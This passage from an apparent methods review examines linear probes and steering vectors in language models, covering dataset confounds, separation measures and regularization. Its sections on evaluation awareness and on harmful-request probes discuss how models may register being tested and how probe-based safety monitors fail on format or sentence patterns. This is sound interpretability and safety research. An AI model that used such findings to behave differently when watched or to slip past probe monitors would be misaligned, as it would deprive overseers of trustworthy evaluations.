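Scores can also be too high because the training and test sets overlap in content. Bhardwaj and colleagues held out whole robot runs for this reason, and the same problem arises with text. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) built sets of prompts by putting about 22 items per class, such as European and Asian places, into four sentence templates each. If a researcher put a random 80 percent of such prompts in the training set, more than 99 percent of test prompts would share their item with at least one training prompt. A probe could then score well by memorizing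 the class of each item. To prevent this, researchers have to keep all prompts about one item on the same side of the split. The same applies to all candidate answers to one question and all near-duplicates of one text.

The uncertainty estimate for the score also has to account for the grouping of prompts by item. Treating four prompts about one item as independent tests makes the confidence interval too narrow. Sadeghi and Becker kept each question together with all its answers when they resampled their test data to estimate uncertainty.

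### Separation as a predictor of steering

A separation score describes unaltered activations, but it might help predict what happens when a researcher alters them. Braun tested this on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behavior, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Braun appended to each question either the answer that matches the behavior or the one that does not, and saved the activation at the answer token in layer 13. The steering vector was the mean difference between the matching and non-matching activations over 250 pairs. Braun then added this vector to the model's activations while it answered 500 other questions, and measured how much the model's preference for the matching answer increased.

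Steering worked on average, but it moved the preference the wrong way for about a third of the questions, with a range of 3 to 50 percent across datasets. Datasets with a higher d′ along the mean-difference line had larger average effects and fewer questions where the preference moved the wrong way. Both correlations were statistically significant. In a shorter paper on the same experiments, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) conclude that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behavior.

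Braun also measured d′ along two other directions, one from logistic regression and one from linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the mean difference for the spread within each class. Along both, the classes hardly overlapped, even for behaviors that respond poorly to steering. This is unsurprising because Braun fitted these directions to 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each and measured d′ on the same activations. Across datasets, d′ along the discriminant direction did not correlate significantly with d′ along the mean-difference line. The evidence therefore supports d′ along the mean-difference line as a predictor, but not Braun's broader conclusion that separation predicts steering whichever direction is used to measure it.

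Bhattarai and Alhanai repeated the comparison with six newer models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They built the steering vector and computed the separation measures on half of each dataset, then steered on the other half. They measured steerability as the slope of the model's average preference against steering strength. Each combination of dataset and layer was one observation. Across all models, SNR correlated with steerability at r = 0.76. The table gives the correlations for SNR and three other measures, first for each model and then for all models together after removing average differences between datasets or between layers.

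| Measure | Range over six models | Dataset differences removed | Layer differences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Average alignment of each pair's difference with the mean difference | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity (higher if fewer random dimensions are enough to separate the classes) | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the pair differences | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

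Part of the correlation may come from the length of the steering vector. Both studies add the mean difference at its full length, so a behavior with a longer mean difference is steered more strongly, and SNR contains the square of that length. On the persona datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the full ratio predicted steerability better than either half alone in five of the six models, so length is probably not the whole explanation. A cleaner test would compare vectors that have the same length or that disturb unrelated text equally.

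To find out why SNR predicts steering, Bhattarai and Alhanai also generated artificial activations in which they knew the feature's true direction. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction. In these data, however, the two classes differed only in the feature, and everything else was random noise. The experiment therefore shows that SNR can detect a mean difference distorted by noise, but it didn't test whether SNR can detect one that points to a confound. A confound that differs cleanly between the classes would also produce a high SNR. Bhattarai and Alhanai describe their results as correlational.

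In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, from personality traits to imitations of public figures, and found almost no correlation (−0.045) between separation and steering success. They measured separation as the raw difference between averages, without dividing by the spread within each class. The paper describes this measure in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores. They measured success by how strongly the steered answers expressed the trait, not by how much steering had changed them. The result is a reason not to rely on raw distance, but it does not contradict the findings on d′ and SNR.

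Probe accuracy also seems to be a poor guide, at least for choosing which layer to steer. Billa trained logistic-regression probes on Gemma-2-2B for five kinds of task, such as arithmetic and continuing a sequence, and all exceeded 93 percent accuracy at every layer. For sequences, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the probability of the target answer by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. For arithmetic, the layer with the most accurate probe was nearly as good as the best one (0.113 against 0.130).

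Class imbalance may explain the high accuracy better than the number of dimensions does. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer that Billa used for steering. If the probe had to pick out those 10, always answering "no" would have scored 97.7 percent. Billa attributes the accuracy to the number of dimensions, which lets logistic regression separate any two groups. That explains a perfect fit to the training data, but these scores came from cross-validation, which tests each probe on examples left out of its training.

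A better predictor of steering effects in Billa's experiments was how often the model's output layer produced the correct answer when applied directly to an earlier layer's activation. Across 23 or 24 pairs of categories, the peak value of this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in each of five models. Some of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both. Among concepts with a peak above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and at least 0.84 in the other three. The measure depends on whether the activation already points toward the right output, not only on whether the classes are far apart.

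Sadeghi and Becker compared many directions for the same concept and found that the direction that best separates the concept's classes differs from the one that steers it best. This does not necessarily contradict the results of Braun and of Bhattarai and Alhanai, because those results come from comparing many concepts, always along the mean difference.

Both results can be true because a high d′ can come from either a large gap between the class averages or a small spread within the classes. For a given concept, the gap is largest along the mean difference, so any other direction with a higher d′ must have a smaller spread. A smaller spread makes the concept easier to read, but it does not make a push along that direction more effective. Across concepts, a high d′ along the mean difference can reflect a large and consistent gap, which is what the steering vector adds to the activations.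 A researcher can therefore use d′ or SNR to guess which behaviors will respond to a mean-difference vector, but not to choose the best steering direction for one behavior.

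## Dataset confounds: what else differs between the two classes

None of these measures depends on why the two classes differ. They may differ in the labeled property or in a confound, a property such as topic, length or punctuation that varies with the label and could produce the separation by itself. Confounds are most likely when a researcher takes the two classes from different datasets, which is often the easiest way to get labeled text.

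### How a confound produces perfect separation

Suppose that the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, that a confound c also takes the values +1 and −1, and that each shifts the activation along its own direction:

h = y·a + c·d + noise

Here a is the direction for the labeled property and d the direction for the confound. If every item has c = y, the formula reduces to h = y·(a + d) + noise. The mean difference is then 2(a + d), and we cannot tell from the activations how much of it comes from a. If the model does not represent the labeled property, a is zero, but the classes still separate along d. Collecting more data from the same two sources does not help, because c equals y in the new items too.

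A confound can also consist of many small differences. If several features vary independently within each class, the squares of their d′ values add up. A feature with a d′ of 0.4 barely separates the classes on its own (AUROC 0.61), but 100 such features together have a d′ of 4 (AUROC 0.998). Two datasets that different people wrote for different purposes can easily differ in 100 small ways, so it is no surprise when a probe separates them perfectly.

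### One benchmark for each type of reasoning

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, the confound was complete. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model has distinct internal states for deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation). They took 250 problems of each type, 750 in all, from three benchmarks:

| Reasoning type | Benchmark | Answer options | Model's accuracy (%) |
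|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | LogiQA 2.0, logic problems about a short passage | 4 | 73.2 |
| Induction | ARC-Challenge, school science questions | 4 | 93.6 |
| Abduction | αNLI, choosing the better explanation of two observations | 2 | 91.2 |

The 100 percent accuracy mentioned earlier comes from a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers. The researchers attribute the whole separation to format, but their evidence cannot show that format explains all of it.

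They first trained a probe to predict which benchmark a problem came from, and it also reached 100 percent. This adds nothing, because each reasoning label corresponds to exactly one benchmark. Next, they tried a classifier that saw only the number of answer options. It scored 33.3 percent, which is chance. This is odd, because it should reach 66.7 percent by recognizing every αNLI problem and putting all the others in one of the two remaining classes. A probe restricted to LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, was still nearly perfect, so the number of options can't be the only difference.

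The main evidence comes from residualizing, which means predicting each activation from the suspected confounds and subtracting the prediction. The researchers used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks its coefficients, to predict each activation from the problem's source, its number of options and the length of the model's response. When they trained new probes on what remained, accuracy fell from 100 percent to about 33.5 percent.

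This drop would have happened whatever caused the separation. Ordinary regression on the source makes each source's average residual zero, and ridge regression makes it nearly zero. Each source was also one of the three classes, so all three classes had practically the same average afterward. If balanced classes have exactly equal averages, logistic regression cannot improve on w = 0, because the slope of its loss is zero there and the loss has only one minimum. The same regression would have reduced the probe to chance even if the three benchmarks had looked identical and the model had represented the reasoning type perfectly.

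The result therefore shows that this dataset cannot separate a signal for reasoning type from the source, not that the activations lacked such a signal. The researchers acknowledge that regressing out the source may remove genuine signal, and they leave a milder test, regressing out only the number of options and the response length, to future work. That test would not isolate reasoning type either, because the benchmarks also differ in vocabulary and topic. Regressing out response length is also questionable, because the model writes its response after the probed activation. If deduction takes more words, controlling for length removes part of the effect of reasoning type.

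The paper makes a better argument based on the imperfect labels. Some ARC questions probably require a mix of reasoning types, so a probe that detected reasoning type should misclassify a few of them. Perfect accuracy is more consistent with a probe that detects the source of the question. The strength of this argument depends on how many questions are mislabeled, which the researchers did not measure.

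They also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5 percent of the time, against 33.3 percent by chance, and they infer that the model reasons in largely the same way for all three types. With 750 independent responses, however, 42.5 percent would be about five standard errors above chance. The measure is crude, but it detects a small difference between the types.

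Finally, the researchers steered the model along the line between the two class averages on up to 15 problems that it had previously got wrong. It answered 40.0 percent correctly, against an average of 31.7 percent for 20 random directions of the same size. Five of the 20 did at least as well as the chosen direction, which gives p = 6/21, or 0.286. On 15 problems, the gap is little more than one problem. The chosen direction would have had to beat all 20 random ones to reach significance. The experiment provides no evidence that the model uses this direction, but it was too small to rule that out.

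The source is still the most likely explanation for the 100 percent result, because differences between benchmarks are enough to produce it. Researchers need problems of different reasoning types from one source to test whether activations differ by reasoning type. The paper suggests using the subtypes within LogiQA.

### Evaluation awareness and benchmark format

Evaluation awareness means that a model registers that it is being tested. Safety benchmarks would be misleading if a model behaved better during tests than in ordinary use, so several groups have used probes to look for evaluation awareness. They often compare benchmark questions with messages from real users, which lack the benchmarks' rigid format.

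Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a crossed design to separate context from format, pairing each context (evaluation or deployment) with each format (benchmark or casual). The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from the standard benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The casual deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite ShareGPT prompts as benchmark items. The casual evaluation prompts were opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues.

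The standard probe was trained on the usual comparison between benchmark questions and casual ShareGPT prompts. The crossed probe was trained on all four cells and tested on a held-out fifth of the prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Context and format | Source | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
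| Evaluation, benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Evaluation, casual | MuTual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Deployment, casual | ShareGPT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Deployment, benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe depends on format. It classified 94.5 percent of the rewritten user prompts as "evaluation", and the figure was similar at the other layers studied. Devbunova sampled the casual ShareGPT prompts to match the lengths of the benchmark questions, so length does not explain the result. Formal language does not explain it either, because the probe classified almost none of the user prompts as "evaluation" when DeepSeek-V3 gave them an academic tone but no benchmark structure. Some early rewrites included an answer that DeepSeek-V3 had added. Removing those answers raised the share classified as "evaluation" from 55–70 percent to about 94 percent.

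Devbunova interprets the crossed probe's success as evidence that it learned the context. But both deployment cells still come from ShareGPT, and neither evaluation cell does. A probe could learn to tell ShareGPT content from everything else, or learn to recognize four sources. If each source forms a tight cluster and the four cluster centers do not all lie in one plane, then by Cover's theorem, any two of the clusters can be separated from the other two by a hyperplane. So the crossed probe could succeed even if the two evaluation cells had nothing in common.

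A simple control would be to train a probe on a grouping that matches neither context nor format, with benchmark questions and casual ShareGPT prompts in one class and the remaining two cells in the other. If this probe did equally well, the crossed probe's accuracy would be no evidence that the model represents context.

Both probes in the study classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as "deployment", although these are collections of harmful requests for safety testing. Devbunova concludes that such probes should not serve as general safety monitors. The result also suggests that the sources of the prompts matter, since the crossed probe failed on the only new evaluation sources it was tested on. This isn't conclusive, because a bare harmful request may give the model no sign that it is a test.

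It is unclear whether format should count as a confound for probes of evaluation awareness. A model might reasonably infer from a question with four lettered options that it is being tested. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked models to classify prompts and explain their answers. Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90 percent of the reasons from models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, and about 60 percent near 12 billion. A probe for evaluation awareness should detect the model's conclusion that it is being tested, but a probe trained on benchmark questions may detect only their format.

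### Attempts to find more than format

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. When they asked the models to classify Devbunova's prompts, the best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 0.508, compared with 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts. The models' answers therefore seem to depend on format much as the standard probe does.

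Nayan and colleagues argue that the activations nevertheless contain a more robust signal. They trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using prompts from a dataset on situational awareness, then changed the prompts. In one version they added a request for a response in a fixed data format, and in two others they added an opening statement that the assistant was being tested. The model's accuracy at telling evaluation from deployment fell from 57.5 percent to as low as 33.8 percent, but the probe's AUROC stayed above 0.98. They conclude that the changes disrupt the model's answer but leave its internal representation intact.

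A simpler possible explanation is that the probe kept detecting each prompt's source while the model correctly changed its answers. With the shorter of the two statements about testing, the model's accuracy rose by 27.5 points on evaluation prompts and fell by 57 points on deployment prompts, so it was classifying many more prompts as tests. That is sensible when the prompt includes a statement that it is a test. The labels, however, still depended on where each prompt originally came from, and so did the probe's ranking. AUROC also would not change if all the probe's scores shifted equally toward "evaluation".

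Nayan and colleagues also took probe directions from a separate set of contrasting prompts and tested them on the crossed data. In ten Gemma models, the best layer reached an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.75. Averaged over all layers and models, the AUROC was only about 0.51, so much of the apparent success may come from choosing the best layer after seeing the results.

Their steering results are stronger. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they added an evaluation direction at three layers at once, and the model's AUROC for telling test transcripts from real ones fell from 0.676 to 0.552. A random vector changed it by only 0.009. Steering also changed the share of harmful requests that succeeded by 7.5 percentage points, upward when they steered toward evaluation and downward when they steered toward deployment. The direction therefore affects behavior, but it may still mix evaluation with format, since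 the model's judgments also rely on format.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their direction without benchmark text. They took the mean difference in last-token activations between the two sides of 16 prompt pairs, which differed only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then used the direction to distinguish MASK, an honesty benchmark, from WildChat, a collection of real user messages. In all six models, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

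Matched pairs keep many confounds out of the direction, but the test data can still contain them. MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length, and a direction that overlaps slightly with any of these could separate the two datasets. The direction's sign was also unstable. When Heidari and colleagues averaged scores over all tokens in Nemotron-49B, the middle layers had an AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK, meaning that benchmark prompts tended to score as deployment. A threshold set on two other benchmarks then gave below-chance accuracy on MASK.

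Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the probe predicted what each model wrote. Another language model rated 3,000 of each model's responses to MASK prompts on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing the answer because of a test). The rank correlation between probe score and rating never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value.

That number looks worse than it is, because at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses were rated zero. If a share p of responses gets a nonzero rating, even a probe that ranked all of them first could reach a correlation of only about √(3p(1 − p)). This limit is 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where p is 6.1 percent, and 0.07 for Nemotron-49B, where p is 0.17 percent. The comparison with random directions is more informative. In four of the six models, the evaluation direction's highest correlation was below the random baseline, and in the other two it was only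 slightly above (0.188 against 0.134, and 0.159 against 0.124).

Steering along the same direction did change what the models wrote. Pushing toward evaluation raised the average rating by as much as 0.2 points in Olmo3-32B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and sometimes returned nothing. The largest steering vectors had about the same norm as the activations, and Heidari and colleagues describe random-direction controls for the classification and correlation results but not for steering. The direction comes from prompts that mention an evaluator, so adding it may simply introduce the idea of an evaluator. The model would then write about being tested, but this would not show that it uses the direction when given a real benchmark.

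Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across 37 models and found only one significant correlation among the 15 pairs. The probe's score did not predict how well a model recognized test transcripts (correlation −0.11). A researcher who reports one of these measures should therefore not assume that it can substitute for the others.

### Harmful requests and their sentence patterns

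Probes for harmful prompts have a similar problem. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, taking each class from a different dataset. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95 percent, so wording alone was enough to separate most of the prompts.

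To find out what the probes detected, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep the sentence pattern, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change the pattern as well. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the probes classified correctly for AdvBench.

| Model | Harmful originals | Harmless, same pattern | Harmless, paraphrased |
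|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes classified about three quarters of the harmless versions as harmful when the pattern stayed the same. Most of these errors disappeared after paraphrasing, although the meaning had not changed. Paraphrasing the harmful originals would have been a useful control. If the probes had classified those as harmless too, it would have confirmed that their classifications do not depend on meaning. The paraphrases also differ from the originals in having GPT-4o's style.

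When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly to classify the original prompts as harmful or harmless, the models got 96.5 to 100 percent right. The models could therefore recognize harm, but the training data gave the probes an easier way to separate the classes. A confounded probe's failure on new data is thus weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Wang and colleagues also tested probes on new datasets, and some of the probes detected almost none of the harmful requests. These results measure accuracy at a fixed threshold on sets with only one class, so a shift in all the scores could explain the low detection rates. AUROC on a mixture of new harmful and harmless prompts would have been more informative.

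### Remedies and their limits

A crossed design is the most direct remedy because it removes the correlation between confound and label. It works only for the properties that the researcher crosses, and filling the cells that rarely occur naturally can create new confounds. In Devbunova's data, for example, only one cell contains text by DeepSeek-V3. Using several sources for each cell and having the same model rewrite prompts in every cell would reduce both problems.

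Matching selects examples so that the classes have the same distribution of a confound. To match lengths, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of ShareGPT prompts from each, which left 1,076 prompts per class. Before matching, the median lengths were 248 and 113 characters. Matching takes little effort and leaves the text unchanged, but it discards data and controls only for confounds the researcher measures. Devbunova matched only the two cells used to train the standard probe. The MuTual prompts remained shorter and the rewritten ones slightly longer, so length was not fully balanced for the crossed probe.

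Minimal pairs are two versions of one text that differ only in the property of interest. They control for topic, length and style, but the wording used to express the difference can itself be a confound. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, keeping the task text identical within each pair. Directions from the same wording and different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction). Directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees.

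The wording even determined whether larger models appeared more aware of evaluation. Noël tested four sizes of Qwen2.5 with three descriptions of ordinary use, keeping the announcement of an evaluation the same. The correlation between model size and probe score was +0.94 with one description, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with the third. Four models is a small sample, but each wording gave a similar trend on separate halves of the test items. Adding more tasks to a single wording barely makes comparisons between models more reliable, so researchers who use minimal pairs should vary the wording and report the result for each version.

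Testing a probe on held-out datasets shows whether it works beyond those it was trained on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested probes for harmful prompts and attempts to hijack AI agents this way, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Eleven of the datasets each contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe could predict the label by recognizing the dataset. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, but 0.912 over all held-out predictions when each dataset was left out in turn. In three other models, the drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.165.

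Part of the drop may come from combining the scores of separately trained probes, whose thresholds can differ. Still, 0.912 is far above chance, and training on many sources seems to help. On Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's probe detected 90.8 percent of AdvBench without training on any of it. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained on a single harmful dataset detected 41.7 or 15.2 percent, depending on the dataset. The two studies used different classifiers and different harmless data, so the comparison is rough.

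A held-out source is a useful test only if it differs from the training sources in the relevant way. If all the harmful datasets consist of short commands, a probe that detects short commands will pass. Fomin notes that this test underestimates the problem when datasets share a methodology, and that it does not measure how well the probe resists attackers who try to evade it. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Removing the dataset directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34.4 on another, which suggests that the directions for dataset and harm partly overlap.

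Residualizing can help when the confound and the label are not identical. In the formula h = y·a + c·d + noise, suppose that both values of y and of c are equally common and that r is the correlation between y and c. Regressing h on c alone gives the coefficient d + r·a, because c also picks up part of the label's effect. Subtracting the prediction leaves

h − c·(d + r·a) = (y − r·c)·a + noise

The variance of y − r·c is 1 − r². If c matches y in 90 percent of items, r is 0.8 and 36 percent of the label's variance remains. If c always matches y, r is 1 and none remains, as happened with the three reasoning benchmarks. An uneven mix of sources also affects the clinical triage data discussed later.

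A better method is to regress h on y and c together in the training data and subtract only c·d. This removes the confound and preserves a, as long as the effects are linear and the researcher has measured the confound. The regression can separate d from a only by using items where c and y differ. With few such items the estimate is unreliable, and with none the researcher has to collect new data.

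## Why the best separating direction may not be the one the model uses

A probe can predict a label perfectly from a direction that the model ignores, even when the dataset has no confounds. An activation with only two entries is enough to show how. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

h₁ = y + noise

h₂ = 0.01·y

where the noise follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. Suppose that the model outputs the sign of h₁. It is then right 84 percent of the time, because the noise reverses the sign in the other 16 percent. A probe with w = (0, 100) and b = 0 is always right, since h₂ has no noise and 100·h₂ equals y exactly. But the output does not depend on h₂, so nothing a researcher does to h₂ will change it. Adding 0.02 to h₂ is enough to move the probe's reading from −1 to +1, and the model still gives the same answer as before.

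The mean difference, (2, 0.02), is within one degree of the h₁ axis. Adding it to the activations of the negative class raises the share of positive outputs from 16 to 84 percent, so it steers well, but it is only 84 percent accurate as a probe.

The best separating direction can differ from the one the model uses because d′ can be high even when the gap between the classes is tiny. The model's later layers have fixed weights, so a gap of 0.02 affects the output only if those weights are large in that direction.

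Training the probe on the model's outputs instead of y would help in this example, because only h₁ predicts the outputs perfectly, but it would not work in general. If a third entry were an exact copy of h₁ that the model ignored, both entries would predict the outputs equally well.

### Weights that cancel noise

A probe can also give a large weight to an entry that carries no information about the label. Let h₁ = y + n and h₂ = n, where n is random noise independent of y. The probe w = (1, −1) is perfect because h₁ − h₂ = y. Its two weights are equally large, even though h₂ only cancels the noise in h₁.

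*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in brain recordings, where one sensor might pick up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another only the heartbeat. Neuroscientists often read a classifier's weights as a map of where in the brain a process takes place, and such a map would include the heartbeat sensor. In another of the paper's examples, the class averages differ in one channel but not in the other, and the two channels have correlated noise. The best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, which raises the correlation between score and class from 0.83 to 0.92.

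Haufe and colleagues call w a *filter*, because it extracts a signal from the data. They contrast it with a *pattern*, which gives the strength and sign with which the signal appears in each channel. For a single signal, the pattern is

a = Σₓw / Var(w·x)

where x is the data vector and Σₓ is its covariance matrix. The diagonal of this matrix holds the variance of each entry, and the other cells hold the covariance of each pair of entries. In the noise-canceling example, if n has a variance of 1, then h₁ has a variance of 2, h₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. So Σₓw = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), which correctly shows that the label appears only in h₁.

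A test of the formula for converting classifier weights into signal patterns used 100 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 channels. A signal related to the class made up 10 percent of the data, a distractor 60 percent, and random noise the rest. The weights of three classifiers correlated with the signal's true pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76. After conversion, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. The classifiers also put large weights on a group of channels that contained the distractor but no signal. These weights were stable across the datasets, so a significance test would have found them significant.

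A pattern shows where a signal appears in the activations, but not what the network does with it. In the noise-canceling example, the model's later layers might compute h₁ − h₂. Training could well produce that computation, because it is the most accurate one. The model would then use h₂, so changing h₂ would change the output, even though the pattern's entry for h₂ is zero. Neither the filter nor the pattern is enough to determine which direction the model uses.

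### The discriminant and the mean difference

Both examples follow from one formula. Let Δμ be the mean difference and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. The direction with the highest d′ is the linear discriminant,

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. If both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC. When the entries vary independently within each class, each weight is simply the gap between the class averages divided by the variance. For example, if h₂ in the first example also had a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001, the weights would be 2/1 = 2 for h₁ and 0.02/0.000001 = 20,000 for h₂. When the entries are correlated, the same formula produces weights that cancel noise.

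Applying the formula for patterns to the discriminant gives a multiple of Δμ, so the mean difference is the pattern that belongs to the best filter. This suggests why researchers often steer with it. Suppose that for small changes the model's output score is roughly r·h for some vector r. Then, whatever r is, adding Δμ changes the score by r·Δμ, which is the average difference in score between the two classes. Adding the discriminant need not change the score by that difference or even in the same direction.

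This argument has two limits. A push along r changes the score more than a push of the same length along the mean difference. The mean difference also includes any confounds in the dataset, so a push along it may have its effect through them.

### How a penalty on large weights changes the probe

Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights when they train a probe, mainly so that it predicts new data better. This practice, regularization, also changes the probe's direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out the effect for ridge regression, which chooses w to minimize the sum of squared errors plus λ‖w‖². They rewrite the activations in terms of their principal directions, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. The weight on each principal direction is then

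weight = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Here the covariance is between the activation's position along that direction and the target, the variance is of that position, and n is the number of examples. With λ = 0, this is ordinary regression, which gives the same direction as the discriminant when the label has two classes.

In a sample of n examples, the activations' position along any direction has a small covariance with the target by chance, typically about σ·σ_f/√n, where σ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the position and the target. Ordinary regression then gives that direction a weight of about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ approaches zero. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, the weight is at most about σ·σ_f·√n/λ, which shrinks toward zero as σ does. Directions in which the activations barely vary can therefore dominate an unregularized probe but have almost no weight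 in a regularized one.

The formula amplifies a small genuine covariance in the same way, such as that of h₂ in the first example. In that example, a penalty of λ/n = 0.1 rotates the probe from the h₂ axis to within about 6 degrees of the h₁ axis. The probe's accuracy falls from 100 to 84 percent, but moving the activations along its weight vector now changes the model's output. As λ grows further, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which for a two-class label point along the difference between the class means.

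The same penalty hardly affects the noise-canceling example, where the weights change from (1, −1) to a multiple of (1.1, −1). A ridge penalty suppresses weights on directions with little variance, but the noise that a probe has to cancel often has high variance. So Haufe and colleagues can be right to argue that regularization does not make a classifier's weights interpretable, and Emneby and colleagues can also be right to recommend it for finding directions that affect the output.

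### Birth years and hidden states

Emneby and colleagues tested the effect of regularization on two networks. One is a small transformer that other researchers had trained to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible prediction depends on the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, and this probability can be computed exactly. Emneby and colleagues trained probes to predict the three probabilities from the activations. They then edited the activations so that a probe would output different probabilities, and compared the network's next prediction with the one those probabilities imply.

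The unregularized probe's squared error was about 42 times smaller than the regularized probe's (0.000095 against 0.0040). But editing the activations along the unregularized probe's weights hardly changed the network's output, and the intervention error was about 110 times larger than with the regularized probe (0.214 against 0.00195). One principal direction held 91.5 percent of the unregularized probe's squared weight, but its variance was only about 10⁻¹⁸, so it contributed practically nothing to the probe's prediction. Most of a probe's weight can therefore lie along a direction that hardly affects the model's output or the probe's prediction.

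The other network is Llama-2-7B, which they gave 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They probed the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name for the person's birth year. To test a direction, they took two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the first person's position along the direction with the second's. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its prediction for the first person should move toward the 1980s. The intervention loss is the squared distance, in decades, between the new prediction and the second person's decade. For comparison, they also trained a direction on the outcomes of these interventions, regardless of how well it predicts birth years.

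| Direction | Prediction error (training data) | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the intervention-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularized probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Regularized probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Trained on interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The loss is also 13.7 without any intervention, so intervening along the unregularized probe did not reduce it. The prediction error is scaled so that 1 is no better than always guessing the average year, which means the direction that works best for interventions explains only about 31 percent of the variance in birth years. Even that direction gives only partial control, since a loss of 6.4 corresponds to a typical error of 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 decades without intervention.

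Emneby and colleagues scored these probes on the data used to train them, and the unregularized probe's lead in Llama depends on that choice. When they trained on 80 percent of the prompts and tested on the rest, the unregularized probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the regularized probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Overfitting alone should raise the error by about as much as it rose for the unregularized probe when a regression fits 4,096 weights to 6,400 examples. An ordinary held-out test would have been enough to reject the unregularized probe.

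The small transformer is better evidence that a probe can predict accurately without influencing the output. On held-out sequences, the unregularized probe still had only about a tenth of the regularized probe's error, but it had no effect on the output.

In Llama, swapping two people's positions also moves the activation about 13 times less along the unregularized probe than along the regularized one, because people differ less along that direction. The test therefore shows that the natural variation along the unregularized probe has little effect on the model's answers, which is what matters for the model's ordinary runs. It doesn't show what a larger push would do.

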